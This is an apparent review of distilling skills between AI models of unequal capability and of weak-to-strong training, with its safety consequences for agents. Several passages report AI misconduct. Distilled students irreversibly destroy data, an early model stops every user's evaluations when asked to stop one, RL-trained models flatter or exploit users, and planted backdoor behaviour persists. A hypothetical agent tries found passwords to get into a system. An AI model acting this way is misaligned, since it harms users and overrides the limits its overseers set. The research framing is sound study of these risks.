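| QwQ, 32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3 Thinking, 30B | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 31.2 |
| Magistral-Small, 24B | 71.0 | 68.8 | 22.8 | 47.6 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
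| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, 14B | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 35.2 | 40.2 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3 Thinking, 4B | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 33.3 |

QwQ scored about 6 points lower than the two largest models, but it was a better teacher than the 235-billion-parameter model for all five students and better than the 671-billion-parameter model for four of them.

Only some of these results fit the capacity gap. QwQ's lead over the 671-billion-parameter model fits, since it was 3 to 5 points for the three smallest students and about zero for the two largest. But its lead over the 235-billion-parameter model was 5 to 8 points for students of every size, so that model's traces seem to have suited none of them. Phi-4 was the worst teacher for every student, so picking a small or weak teacher doesn't solve the problem. Across all 11 teachers, neither a teacher's size nor its test score was a good predictor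 of how well its students did. The students also came from different model families, so they differed in more than size.

### Checking whether distillation helps at all

In 2025, Li and colleagues published math experiments as evidence of a capacity gap, but the experiments compared the distilled students only with one another. Kajitsuka and colleagues compared each student with its own score before distillation and found that distillation had made most of the students worse. When that happens, comparing teachers shows only which one lowered the student's score less.

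New experiments used 15 kinds of reasoning puzzle on which the teachers had scored at least 30 points higher than the students on average. The students had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. One comparison used teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters from the same family, and another used two 32-billion-parameter teachers, one that reasons briefly and one that reasons at length. Each student trained on every example its teacher had answered correctly, up to 150 per task.

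With the 14- and 72-billion-parameter teachers, distillation reliably helped on 11 tasks, 8 of which showed the capacity-gap pattern. With the brief and lengthy teachers, it helped on 10 tasks, and only 2 showed the pattern. Kajitsuka and colleagues conclude that the capacity gap does not consistently dominate. They advise trainers to first check that distillation helps, then prefer a teacher that is much stronger than the alternatives.

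Eight tasks out of 11 is stronger support for the capacity gap than that conclusion suggests. The published scores, averaged over all 15 tasks, also fit the predicted pattern. The smaller teacher led by 4.4 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter student, while the larger teacher led by about 2 points for the three larger students. In a separate set of runs, both teachers supplied solutions to the same problems, and the smaller teacher still led by 4.3 points for the smallest student. The brief and lengthy teachers gave the opposite result, with the lengthy one about 2 points better for the smallest student, but those two teachers were about equally accurate on the puzzles, so that comparison is weak evidence about capability.

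The advice to prefer a much stronger teacher rests mainly on two tasks. In one, models had to complete a sequence of brackets. The 72-billion-parameter teacher got 61.2% right, so it supplied 90 correct examples, while the 14-billion-parameter teacher got 31.6% right and supplied 49. Over three runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 49.7% with the stronger teacher and 13.0% with the weaker one. But when both teachers supplied the same problems, the average difference between their students fell from 18.5 points to 3.25. The stronger teacher had helped mostly by supplying more correct answers, and a trainer with plenty of problems could get more correct answers from a weaker teacher too. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated only four tasks with different random seeds, and none of them was among the eight counted as showing the capacity-gap pattern. One of the four, a logic task, was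 left out of that count because distillation did not reliably help on it. It had shown the pattern in its first run, when the smaller teacher led by 7 points for each of the two smallest students. Averaged over three new runs, that lead fell to 1 point for the smallest student and reversed for the next, so some of the eight results could be noise too.

The two studies are therefore mostly compatible. Yang and colleagues gave every teacher 5,000 problems, so a few more correct answers probably mattered less than how well the traces suited the student. But their results contradict the advice about much stronger teachers. The 235-billion-parameter model outscored Magistral-Small by 20 points but was a worse teacher for three of the five students.

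The advice to measure the student before and after training is better supported. On a simple counting task, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 82% before distillation and between 40% and 56% afterward, depending on which of four teachers it copied. All four teachers scored about 90% or more.

### Selecting traces that suit the student

A trainer who has traces from several teachers can choose among them problem by problem. The simplest rule is to keep the traces that the student finds most probable, but these tend to contain little that is new to it. Yang and colleagues look for traces that are improbable overall but whose words are still among the student's top choices. The trainer runs the student over each trace and records two numbers for every token. One is its rank among the tokens the student might have written next. The other is its surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability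 the student gave it. The score for the trace is

sum of ranks / sum of surprisals,

with ranks above 100 counted as 100. A lower score is better.

For example, a token that the student ranks second and gives a probability of 10% has a ratio of 2/2.3, or about 0.9. A token with a probability of 90% has a ratio of about 9.5, because the student has little to learn from it. A token ranked 40th with a probability of 0.1% has a ratio of about 5.8, because it is too far from what the student would write.

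Yang and colleagues used this score to pick one of 33 traces for each problem. The 14-billion-parameter student then scored 78.6, compared with 70.2 for traces picked at random, and the 3-billion-parameter student scored 34.8, compared with 27.9. Four of the five students did better with the selected traces than with those of the best single teacher. A trainer can choose a teacher using a sample of 200 traces from each candidate, which predicted the students' results about as well as the full set.

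The score measures familiarity, so it could favor a trace written in a style familiar to the student but containing arithmetic the student cannot do. Also, nearly all the evidence comes from math, where the student can fail without doing harm.

### Adapting the teacher to the student

Another approach is to change the teacher. Christiano suggested something similar for human demonstrators, who can deliberately take the long road because the learner cannot manage the narrow one. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TeacherGRPO*, first tried training a 3-billion-parameter teacher to match the predictions of its 0.5-billion-parameter student. At first, this raised the student's accuracy after distillation from 30.2% to 38.5% on questions about dates. But the teacher was also learning the student's mistakes. After 80 training steps, the teacher's own accuracy had fallen from 59.2% to 43.8%, and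 a student distilled from it did slightly worse than one distilled from the original teacher.

TeacherGRPO uses reinforcement learning instead:

1. The teacher writes several answers to a question.
2. It earns reward for a correct final answer and for staying close to the student's predictions, at first only at the tokens where the two differ most.
3. It loses reward for long routine passages, but much less for length at steps where either model is uncertain.
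4. After this training, the student learns from the adapted teacher in the usual way.

With standard distillation, the 0.5-billion-parameter student's average over four benchmarks rose from 39.2% to 45.5%, and the teacher also improved slightly. The same method raised the student's score on competition math by less than a point. Across three distillation methods, the scores in the paper's main table give an average gain of 4.9 points for this student and 3.0 for a 270-million-parameter one, though the text lists 7.4 and 3.6.

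Lei and colleagues also compared their method, TeacherGRPO, with two alternatives on two of the benchmarks. Standard distillation averaged 34.9%. Leaving out the hardest 10% of examples raised the average to 38.2%, using an intermediate teacher with 1.5 billion parameters raised it to 38.1%, and TeacherGRPO raised it to 42.7%. Nobody has shown that TeacherGRPO works for large teachers. It also requires the teacher's weights, which companies that sell access to their best models usually withhold.

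### Letting the student act first

Errors matter more when the model is an agent, which works through a task by calling tools such as a search engine or a command line. Each result affects what it does next, so errors can compound. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, address this with a method called SCoRe, which resembles DAgger but lets the student finish the task:

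1. The student learns the basic format from a small set of complete teacher runs.
2. It attempts new tasks by itself.
3. If it fails, the teacher finds the first wrong step and replaces only that step.
4. The student continues from there. If it fails again, the teacher corrects the next error, up to five times.
5. The student trains on the runs that end in success.
6. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, it starts just before its earlier mistakes. It earns most for solving the task, and something for reproducing the teacher's correction or at least avoiding the old mistake.

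Lyu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter student with a 72-billion-parameter teacher on eight math and factual benchmarks. The student averaged 43.0 after copying complete teacher runs, 46.1 after training on corrected runs and 52.3 after the final stage, compared with 51.1 for the teacher. Ordinary reinforcement learning after copying gave 48.2 or 49.2, depending on the algorithm. Correction therefore accounts for about 3 of the 9 points gained, and reinforcement learning for much of the rest.

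The fourth step avoids the mistake that AggreVaTe makes at the fork in the road. The trainer keeps a correction only if the student can finish the task after it, which tends to remove advice that only the teacher could follow. The paper also proves a bound on how much worse the student can do than the teacher, and this bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. Like DAgger's bound, it is weak for a clumsy student that keeps disagreeing with the teacher. It also treats a wasted search and a deleted database as equally bad.

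Trace selection needs only text from several teachers, while SCoRe needs a place where the student can fail safely, such as a copy of the real system. We can't tell which of these methods is best from their scores, because the experiments used different students and tasks.

### Agents that learn from an unsafe teacher

Published studies of distilled agents mostly measure how many tasks the agents complete, and very few measure the damage they do. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026), for example, compares the tool use of a 32-billion-parameter coding agent with that of its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student's successful runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's tool-use patterns and its failed runs shared 19.3%, a difference too small to show that imitation helped. The comparison does not count lost files or skipped backups.

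A distilled agent might delete the wrong file because its teacher had a habit of deleting things, or because it copied a careful teacher's deletions without the teacher's ability to recognize which files were safe to delete. Most of the direct evidence is about teachers with bad habits.

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer destructive tools, such as one that deletes an account, over reversible ones, such as one that suspends it. This teacher then wrote plans for harmless tasks, such as generating a report. The researchers threw out every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove" or "wipe," and trained a copy of the original model on the rest.

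In a simulated system where its actions took effect, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model. A control student, whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible tools, did so in 11.2%. The size of the effect is uncertain, since three training runs gave rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% in a simpler test where the agent only stated its plan. The students mostly obeyed when the instructions explicitly forbade destruction.

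A student can also pick up such habits from ordinary answers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of a 32-billion-parameter teacher, one more willing to accept a risk of harm to people and one less willing. Both wrote correct answers to science and reasoning questions. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on the cautious teacher's answers later avoided the harmful option in 58.7% of management scenarios, while a student trained on the other teacher's answers did so in 31.0%. Excluding the 2% of tokens where the teachers would have chosen differently reduced the difference but did not remove it. The effect was weaker with teachers from another model family.

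Small models can learn safe habits too. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), students of a teacher that followed policy committed no violations, while students of a teacher that often broke policy frequently broke it themselves when they had seen a precedent. Declining a forbidden action takes little skill once the agent recognizes it, so this habit is safer for a less capable student to copy than one that depends on the teacher's skill.

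### Agents that copy a safe teacher without its skill

Behavior that is safe for a capable teacher model can be dangerous for a less capable student to copy. In a hypothetical example, a capable agent clears out old files and wrongly deletes one in 1,000. It deletes them immediately because its mistakes are too rare to justify keeping backups. A student that copies this but misjudges one file in 20 would lose about 10 needed files out of 200, while the teacher would usually lose none. The student should move the files to an archive first. Neither testing the teacher nor searching its runs for unsafe actions would reveal this problem.

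Checking its work might protect the student if the checks were good enough. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on command-line tasks in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*. The agents checked 99.5% of their completed solutions, but the checks caught only 61% of the wrong ones, and the agents repaired only 49% of the errors they caught. When a check found no error, the solution was right just 52% of the time. A student could therefore copy a teacher's habit of checking and still miss errors that the teacher would have caught.

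Luo and colleagues then trained three students to check and repair their work. Each student produced a solution, a stronger teacher took over to check and fix it, and the student learned only from the teacher's part. This raised success rates by 4.5 to 8.6 points compared with copying complete teacher runs, probably because the student saw how to fix the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. Because the teacher makes the repairs, some may be beyond the student's ability. The study measured task completion but not damage, and it did not compare the students' error detection with the teacher's.

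The controls in the study by Dang and colleagues suggest that students can learn to skip checks. When agents only stated a plan, the original model chose a destructive action first in 1.2% of trials. Two control students, whose teachers had no destructive habit, did so in 6.9% and 16.4% of trials. Their teachers wrote short plans with about one tool call, while the original model made three or four, and the students apparently learned to commit to an action at once. This resembles how the math students lost their expressions of doubt. When the agents could look things up freely before acting, both controls were within 2 percentage points of the original model. Teacher and student were the same size, though, so this experiment shows the effect of copying a style rather than of a difference in skill.

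Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, give a theoretical reason to expect harm from a difference in skill. Let R be the probability that a model answers an ordinary request and S the probability that it refuses a hazardous one. In their model,

logit(R) + logit(S) = K, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

and K measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart. They estimate K at about 3.5 for one language model, which could then answer 85% of ordinary requests and refuse 85% of hazardous ones. Suppose a smaller student has a K of only 2. If it copies the teacher's willingness to answer and also accepts 85% of ordinary requests, it will refuse only about 57% of hazardous ones. To refuse 85% of them, it would have to turn away many more ordinary requests than the teacher does.

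The theory also predicts that repeated distillation into students that are too small will reduce K to zero, so that they refuse ordinary and hazardous requests equally often. Du and colleagues checked the formula against data from a model whose refusal threshold varied, but they did not distill any models. A direct test would be to distill a teacher with a good safety record into students of several sizes and count the irreversible losses each student causes on the same tasks. The test would also need students trained to take more precautions than the teacher, to show whether the extra losses come from copying the teacher's margin or would occur anyway.

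## Weak-to-strong training, where the learner is more capable

In distillation, the teacher is usually the stronger model. In weak-to-strong training, a more capable model learns from the labels or judgments of a less capable supervisor. Researchers study this because people may have to train models whose work they cannot fully check. A model that copies a weaker supervisor mostly wastes ability it already has, but in some cases it can still do harm.

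### How much ability the student recovers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard experiment at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a large model on those labels, errors included, and compared it with the same large model fine-tuned on true labels. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

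PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the large model's score after training on true labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 15/20 = 0.75. A student that reproduced all its supervisor's answers would have a PGR of 0.

PGR does not show which errors the student corrected. In this example, the supervisor gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. The student may have corrected 15 of those errors and made no new ones, or corrected 25 and missed 10 questions that the supervisor got right.

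Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, larger students recovered less of it than smaller ones. When predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This is the most worrying result, because companies use such predictions to train their assistants. Jan Leike, a co-author, warned in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people differ from small models, so the experiments support only an argument by analogy. The large models had also learned from human text, which may have made their abilities unusually easy to bring out.

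Two changes to the training helped on some tasks. One rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The other uses a chain of models, each labeling data for a slightly larger one. This helped with chess, but only a little with language tasks and not at all with predicting people's preferences.

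Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods to predict preferences between chat replies, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code.

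The small student therefore already had nearly all the ability it needed. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see their PGR, which depends on the true labels. A trainer who has only a weak supervisor cannot get such a score. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

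### Which errors the student copies

Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so the students must have copied some of the errors. Larger students copied fewer errors, and long training led students to copy more. On language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires true labels.

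Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly what happens for simple linear students. They divide the supervisor's squared error into a part the student can represent, which it inherits, and a part it cannot, which it filters out. In the basic case,

student's error = A + inherited part,

where A is the error the student would have even with true labels. The student beats its supervisor when the filtered part is larger than A. Suppose A is 2 and the supervisor's error of 5 consists of parts of 4 and 1. If the student filters out the 4, its error is 3. If it filters out the 1, its error is 6, worse than the supervisor's. Two equally accurate supervisors can therefore produce very different students.

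Earlier theory tried to predict the gain from how much the student disagrees with its supervisor, which researchers call the misfit. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarizes the result as

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε),

where ε is a remainder that has to be small for the bound to be useful. These analyses often assume that the student could represent the truth exactly. Li and Cai show what can go wrong otherwise. They construct two cases in which a trainer without true labels would see exactly the same data, including the same misfit of 1. In one, the supervisor's error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25. In the other, the supervisor's is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25. Any method of telling the cases apart without true labels is wrong at least half the time in one of them. A limited number of true labels can settle the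 matter, so a trainer should keep some for this purpose.

Whether the student outperforms its teacher also depends on how many of the teacher's labels it trains on. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a linear student with the same capacity as its teacher. The student learns too little about the task if it sees too few labels, and it can reproduce the teacher's noise if it sees too many. With an intermediate number, it can beat the teacher, though its only advantage is having seen a limited number of labels. The paper also cites distillation experiments on language models in which adding more teacher labels eventually removed the gain. However, more labels help when the student has more features than the teacher and the number of features is what limits it.

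### A margin that is wider than necessary

In the worked example of the driver near an edge, the clumsy driver's best margin was 1.10 m. Suppose a steadier learner, with a steering error of s = 0.2 m, copies that margin. The margin is now 5.5 standard deviations, so the learner fails about once in 50 million passes. Its average loss is 1.10 per pass, almost all of it from the margin itself, while its own best policy would lose 0.66. Copying therefore adds 0.44 to the loss per pass, compared with 2.38 when the clumsy learner copied the steady driver.

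The learner also loses out if it copies the clumsy driver's decision to stay at home. The clumsy driver is right to decline any pass worth less than 1.23, but the steadier learner could gain from any pass worth more than 0.66.

This assumes that a failure costs the same whoever causes it. In this example, the cost could rise a great deal before the copied margin became too small. Solving the earlier formula for L gives

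L = c s √(2π) exp(m² / (2s²)) ≈ 1.9 million,

about 40,000 times the original 45.1. Lapses of attention would make the true allowance much smaller. More importantly, the calculation assumes that skill prevents failures, and skill can also make a bad habit more effective.

### When skill increases the power to do harm

Suppose that on one task in 100, an agent is locked out of a system and tries any password it can find. A weak agent gets in on 1% of those attempts, or once in 10,000 tasks, so the habit looks almost harmless. A strong agent with the same habit gets in on 50% of attempts. If each break-in does the same damage, the strong agent does 50 times as much harm. It would do five times as much even if it tried a tenth as often.

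A permissive habit that is harmless in a weak supervisor may therefore be dangerous in a strong student. This inference rests on invented numbers, not an experiment. To test it, researchers could train students of several sizes to have the same permissive habit and measure the damage each does in a simulated system.

The most direct evidence that greater capability can add risk comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected organizations in April 2026. Anthropic found that the model took reckless or destructive actions less often than earlier models, but these actions tended to have more dramatic consequences. In one incident, a researcher asked an early version to stop a single evaluation, and it stopped everyone's similar evaluations. Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless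 novice because experienced guides lead harder climbs. It attributes the added risk to the model's abilities and the new uses they allow, rather than to worse alignment. But people also gave this model more access and supervised it less closely, so we cannot tell from the incidents how much of the harm came from skill alone.

Evidence is mixed on whether stronger models are less inclined to misbehave, which would reduce the danger. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful advice or flattery. When the model acted as a life coach, larger models exploited these users less (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size), apparently because they found safer ways to please them. When the model was a general assistant and had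 to infer from a message what the user wanted to hear, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of +0.81 for advice about harmful activities and +0.72 for political questions.

Results for agents under pressure to meet performance targets are mixed too. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a larger model was sometimes unsafe where a smaller one from the same family was safe, but in the Qwen3.6 family the larger model was much safer.

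The difficulty of removing bad behavior may also depend on a model's size. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured the computation needed to correct risky stated preferences in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It grew roughly as the 0.48 power of model size, so a model 100 times as large would need about nine times as much. This is encouraging because the computation needed for training usually grows faster. But when safety training did not target the trigger for a deliberately planted bad behavior, the behavior persisted at four of the five sizes.

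These studies mostly measure how willing a model is to misbehave, but the inference is about how much harm a willing model can do, so mixed results on willingness are only weak evidence against that inference. A trainer should judge a supervisor's permissive habits by what the student could do with them, even if the supervisor has caused no harm.

### Models that are stronger overall but weaker at a subtask

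A model can be more capable than its supervisor on average and still be worse at part of the job. Suppose a learner steers with an error of 0.2 m by day and 0.4 m at night, while its demonstrator has an error of 0.4 m by day and 0.2 m at night. If nine passes in ten are by day, the learner steers much more accurately on average. The demonstrator keeps the margins that are best for its own steering, 1.10 m by day and 0.60 m at night.

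If the learner copies both margins, it almost never fails by day but fails on 6.7% of night passes, or 0.67% of all passes. The demonstrator fails on about 0.27% of all passes, so the learner fails more than twice as often even though it is the better driver.

PGR can hide a problem like this. In the example with a PGR of 0.75, the student's score might have risen from 60% to 80% on nine tenths of the questions and fallen from 60% to 30% on the rest. The average would still be 75%.

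A student that is stronger in some domains than in others can cause problems in practice. One method found by Wen and colleagues' agents relied heavily on the student's own untrained predictions, which were much weaker on code than on math. The method had a PGR of 0.75 on math but made results worse on code. Rewarding a student for confidence in its own predictions carries a similar risk wherever the supervisor is more accurate. Burns and colleagues found that this reward could lower performance when the student was only slightly stronger than its supervisor.

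A trainer should therefore compare the student with its supervisor on each subtask that could cause serious harm. Where the student is worse, it needs a wider safety margin than the supervisor, whatever its overall score.

### Amplification and distillation

Some proposals for training very capable models make the learner weaker than its demonstrator by design. Paul Christiano's iterated amplification and distillation starts with a human and a simple AI model. As *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* describes it, each round has two steps:

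1. In amplification, the human works on tasks with the help of many copies of the current model.
2. In distillation, a new model learns to do quickly and alone what the human and the copies did together. It then becomes the current model for the next round.

Each new model is meant to be more capable than the last while still behaving as the human would want, but it always learns from a group that has more time and more helpers than it has. Christiano has said that this case was the main reason he objected to mimicry, an objection he illustrated with the block-stacking robot.

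The new model can be better than the old one and still be wrong to copy the group. Suppose a model answers 10% of questions wrongly, and three copies vote. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. A wrong action costs 20, and asking a person first costs 1 and prevents the error. The group's expected loss from acting without asking is 0.028 × 20 = 0.56, so it rightly goes ahead. A new model trained to copy the group is wrong 6% of the time, a clear improvement on 10%. But its expected loss from acting is 1.2, so it should ask, and it has learned not to. (Copies of one model tend to make the same errors, so real voting would help less.)

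### Remedies and replies

One reply to Christiano's objection is that the robot fails because it learned poorly, since a sufficiently good predictor would learn as much of the human's behavior as it could. That may be true of an ideal predictor, but distillation trains a limited model, and the gap between that model and the group it learns from can reopen in every round as the group gains more capable helpers.

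Another reply is to change how the trainer measures resemblance. Suppose the trainer counts a slow success as 1 unit away from a fast one and a collapse as 10 units away from any success, then scores the robot by the average distance needed to turn its outcomes into the human's. A robot that always knocks the blocks over scores 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. A robot that stacks slowly 95% of the time and knocks them over otherwise scores 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. That is the best it can do, so it learns to stack. This works for blocks because it is easy to say which outcomes are similar, but that is much harder for written answers, where changing one word can turn good advice into bad.

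Christiano's remedy is for the demonstrator to adapt to the learner. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he describes a game in which an evaluator model tries to distinguish the human's work from the learner's. The human and the learner each try to produce work that looks like the other's, but the human must always complete the task. In the block-stacking example, the human would stack slowly. In the voting example, the group would ask a person whenever the new model ought to, even though the group does not need to.

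The learner is never rewarded for results in the outside world, so Christiano thinks it is less likely to find a harmful way to achieve them. But it can learn only what it and the human can both do in the same way. If the human can only walk and the robot can only crawl, the human cannot teach the robot to move. The human also has to understand how the evaluator tells the human's behavior from the learner's.

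A different remedy is to have the human and their helpers score the new model's actions instead of demonstrating their own. The model can then score well by succeeding slowly, even if nobody has demonstrated a slow success. Christiano and the research organization Ought moved toward this approach. But the model may learn actions that fool the scorer.

To limit that risk, the trainer can keep the model close to imitation, for example by choosing at random from the best-scoring 1% of the actions an imitator would take. No action can then become more than 100 times as likely as it was under imitation. In the version of the block task where the human stacked slowly once in 1,000 trials, the imitator stacked slowly about 2% of the time, so the best 1% would all be slow successes. This method doesn't help if the imitator never stacks slowly, because there are no slow successes to choose from.

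Christiano thinks such limits might help but are tricky. He mainly argues that the scorer has to be hard to fool anyway, because a competitive system will need to search through many possible actions when people use it. A critic replied that the human and their helpers can adapt that search to each situation, whereas a training algorithm applies the same safeguards everywhere. Christiano hopes amplification can also make the scorer harder to fool, but he acknowledges that it would remove only the weaknesses that came from the human, not those introduced by training or any limits on what the distilled model can learn.

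*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* objects more broadly that no concrete version of the scheme seems to solve all its problems at once. Answering this objection would take a working example in which the distilled model stays safe over several rounds, including on tasks where it is less capable than the group it copies.

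## Testing the learner and letting it stop or ask

A demonstrator's safety record does not reliably predict how often a less capable learner will fail, whatever the training method, so the trainer has to test the learner itself. When failures are too rare or too dangerous to test for, the trainer can also let the learner stop or ask for help.

### Measuring the learner's own failures

The trainer should begin by having the learner do what the demonstrator does and counting how often it fails. In the first worked example, the learner could drive 0.6 m from a painted line in an empty parking lot instead of from a real edge. The clumsy learner would cross the line on 6.7% of passes, compared with 0.135% for the demonstrator. The test has to include the demonstrator's riskiest choices, such as the turn onto the narrow road. It also needs many passes, because even this clumsy learner has a 25%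 chance of completing 20 without crossing the line.

Measuring how far the car strays on each pass is more informative than counting failures. After 200 passes, the trainer's estimate of the learner's steering error would usually fall between 0.36 and 0.44 m. If errors follow a normal distribution, the estimated failure rate at the learner's best margin of 1.10 m would then be between 0.11% and 0.62%. The true rate is 0.29%, so counting failures over 200 passes at that margin would more often than not find none. But 200 passes may not include a serious lapse of attention.

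### Skill or information

If the learner fails too often, the trainer needs to know whether it lacks skill or information. The trainer can find out by giving the learner the demonstrator's observations and testing it again. The driver who has to guess where the edge is would then fail on 0.135% of passes instead of 6.7%, while the clumsy driver would still fail on 6.7%. A hundred passes are enough to tell them apart, because the clumsy driver has about one chance in 1,000 of completing them all without failing.

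A learner that has never had the extra observations will not know how to use them, so the trainer usually has to retrain it with them before testing it. Mammadov and colleagues did this and showed that their students had lacked information rather than ability. For a language model, putting the teacher's extra information in the prompt may be enough.

### Comparing the worst outcomes

Next, the trainer should compare the two agents' worst passes. At the demonstrator's margin, a pass without a failure has a cost of 0.60 for either agent, and 93% of the learner's passes avoid failure. A trainer who looked only at typical passes would see no difference. The average cost is 3.61 for the learner and 0.66 for the demonstrator. Over the worst 10% of passes, the averages are 30.7 for the learner and 1.2 for the demonstrator.

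*RAIL: Risk-Averse Imitation Learning* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) made this comparison for imitators that controlled simulated bodies. (This RAIL is unrelated to the one described earlier.) The imitators learned by GAIL, which rewards a learner for actions that a classifier cannot tell from the expert's. On four of five tasks, the worst 10% of the imitator's runs were worse on average than the worst 10% of the expert's. With a humanoid, for example, the expert's worst runs averaged 4,591 points and the imitator's averaged 1,299. On the fifth task, which used a two-legged walker, the imitator's worst runs were better than the expert's.

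Each of these averages comes from the worst five of 50 runs, so they are imprecise. An imitator's worst runs can also have a bad average because it performs worse overall, without having more disasters. On a task with a robot arm, the imitator's worst runs were on average twice as bad as the expert's, but a plot of 250 runs showed no unusual number of extreme failures. Similar plots for the humanoid and a one-legged hopper showed heavier tails than the expert's. The imitators had the same bodies as their experts, so these failures came from imperfect copying, and a learner with less steady control could do worse.

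The trainer can also include the worst runs in the training objective. When Santara and colleagues added the average cost of the worst 10% of runs to what GAIL minimizes, the worst runs improved on all five tasks and became better than the expert's worst runs on three.

### Comparing confidence with success

The trainer should also check whether the learner succeeds as often as its stated confidence implies. An agent's confidence in each step is not enough to determine how likely it is to complete a task with many steps. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and is right to be 99% confident in each. If errors are independent, it has a 61% chance of completing the task without one. That chance could be as high as 99% if errors tend to occur together, and it falls to 50% if no two errors ever occur in the same attempt.

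*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a review that also reports its own experiments, recommends checking confidence separately early and late in a task, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall average. In all four combinations of model and task that it tested, agents were overconfident about the final result late in the task. In simulated tasks of up to 50 steps, one model typically made its first mistake a third of the way through and another a fifth of the way through. Both stated more than 84% confidence in what they were doing at that step. They got back to where they had been in about six of ten such runs, but completed the task in fewer than one in ten, largely because getting back had used up their remaining steps.

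### How many trials are enough

Suppose the learner completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. To show that its failure rate is below 0.1%, the learner has to complete about 3,000 trials (2,995) without a failure. If it fails once, it needs about 4,740 trials in total.

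Even a good learner can easily fall short of this standard. One with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail less than once in 28,000 trials.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Three thousand passes by day don't show how the learner drives at night, and 3,000 nearly identical prompts may count as only a few independent trials. The learner may behave differently after retraining, so the count has to start again.

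### Failures too rare or too costly to test

The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the loss from a failure. If each failure causes a loss of *L*, and the trainer will accept an expected loss from failures of at most *a* per trial, the failure probability can be at most *a*/*L*. Showing this takes about 3*L*/*a* trials without a failure. With the earlier *L* of 45.1 and *a* = 0.1, that is about 1,350 trials. If *L* were a thousand times as large, it would be about 1.35 million.

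When a failure is irreversible, as on the narrow road, the test can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Testing software agents poses a similar problem, because a run that sends a message or deletes a file changes the environment. The trainer can restore a copy of a file system between runs, but cannot unsend an email to a real customer.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

One response is to train a learner that acts alone only when it is sure enough. Cohen and Hutter, with Neel Nanda, designed the imitator mentioned at the start, which underestimates the probability of each action. It begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step:

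1. It keeps the most plausible models. A model stays if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the more plausible ones.
2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models assigns.
3. It chooses each action with that probability, and with the probability left over it lets the demonstrator choose.

Suppose one plausible model gives braking a probability of 0.7 and accelerating 0.3, and another gives each 0.5. The imitator brakes with probability 0.5, accelerates with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2. If the models agree completely, the imitator never asks.

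In a toy example, the imitator replaces a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. A client leaves when the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the agent. In each of 20 runs, it made about 12,000 recommendations and asked the agent for help with about 490 of them, or 4%. No client left.

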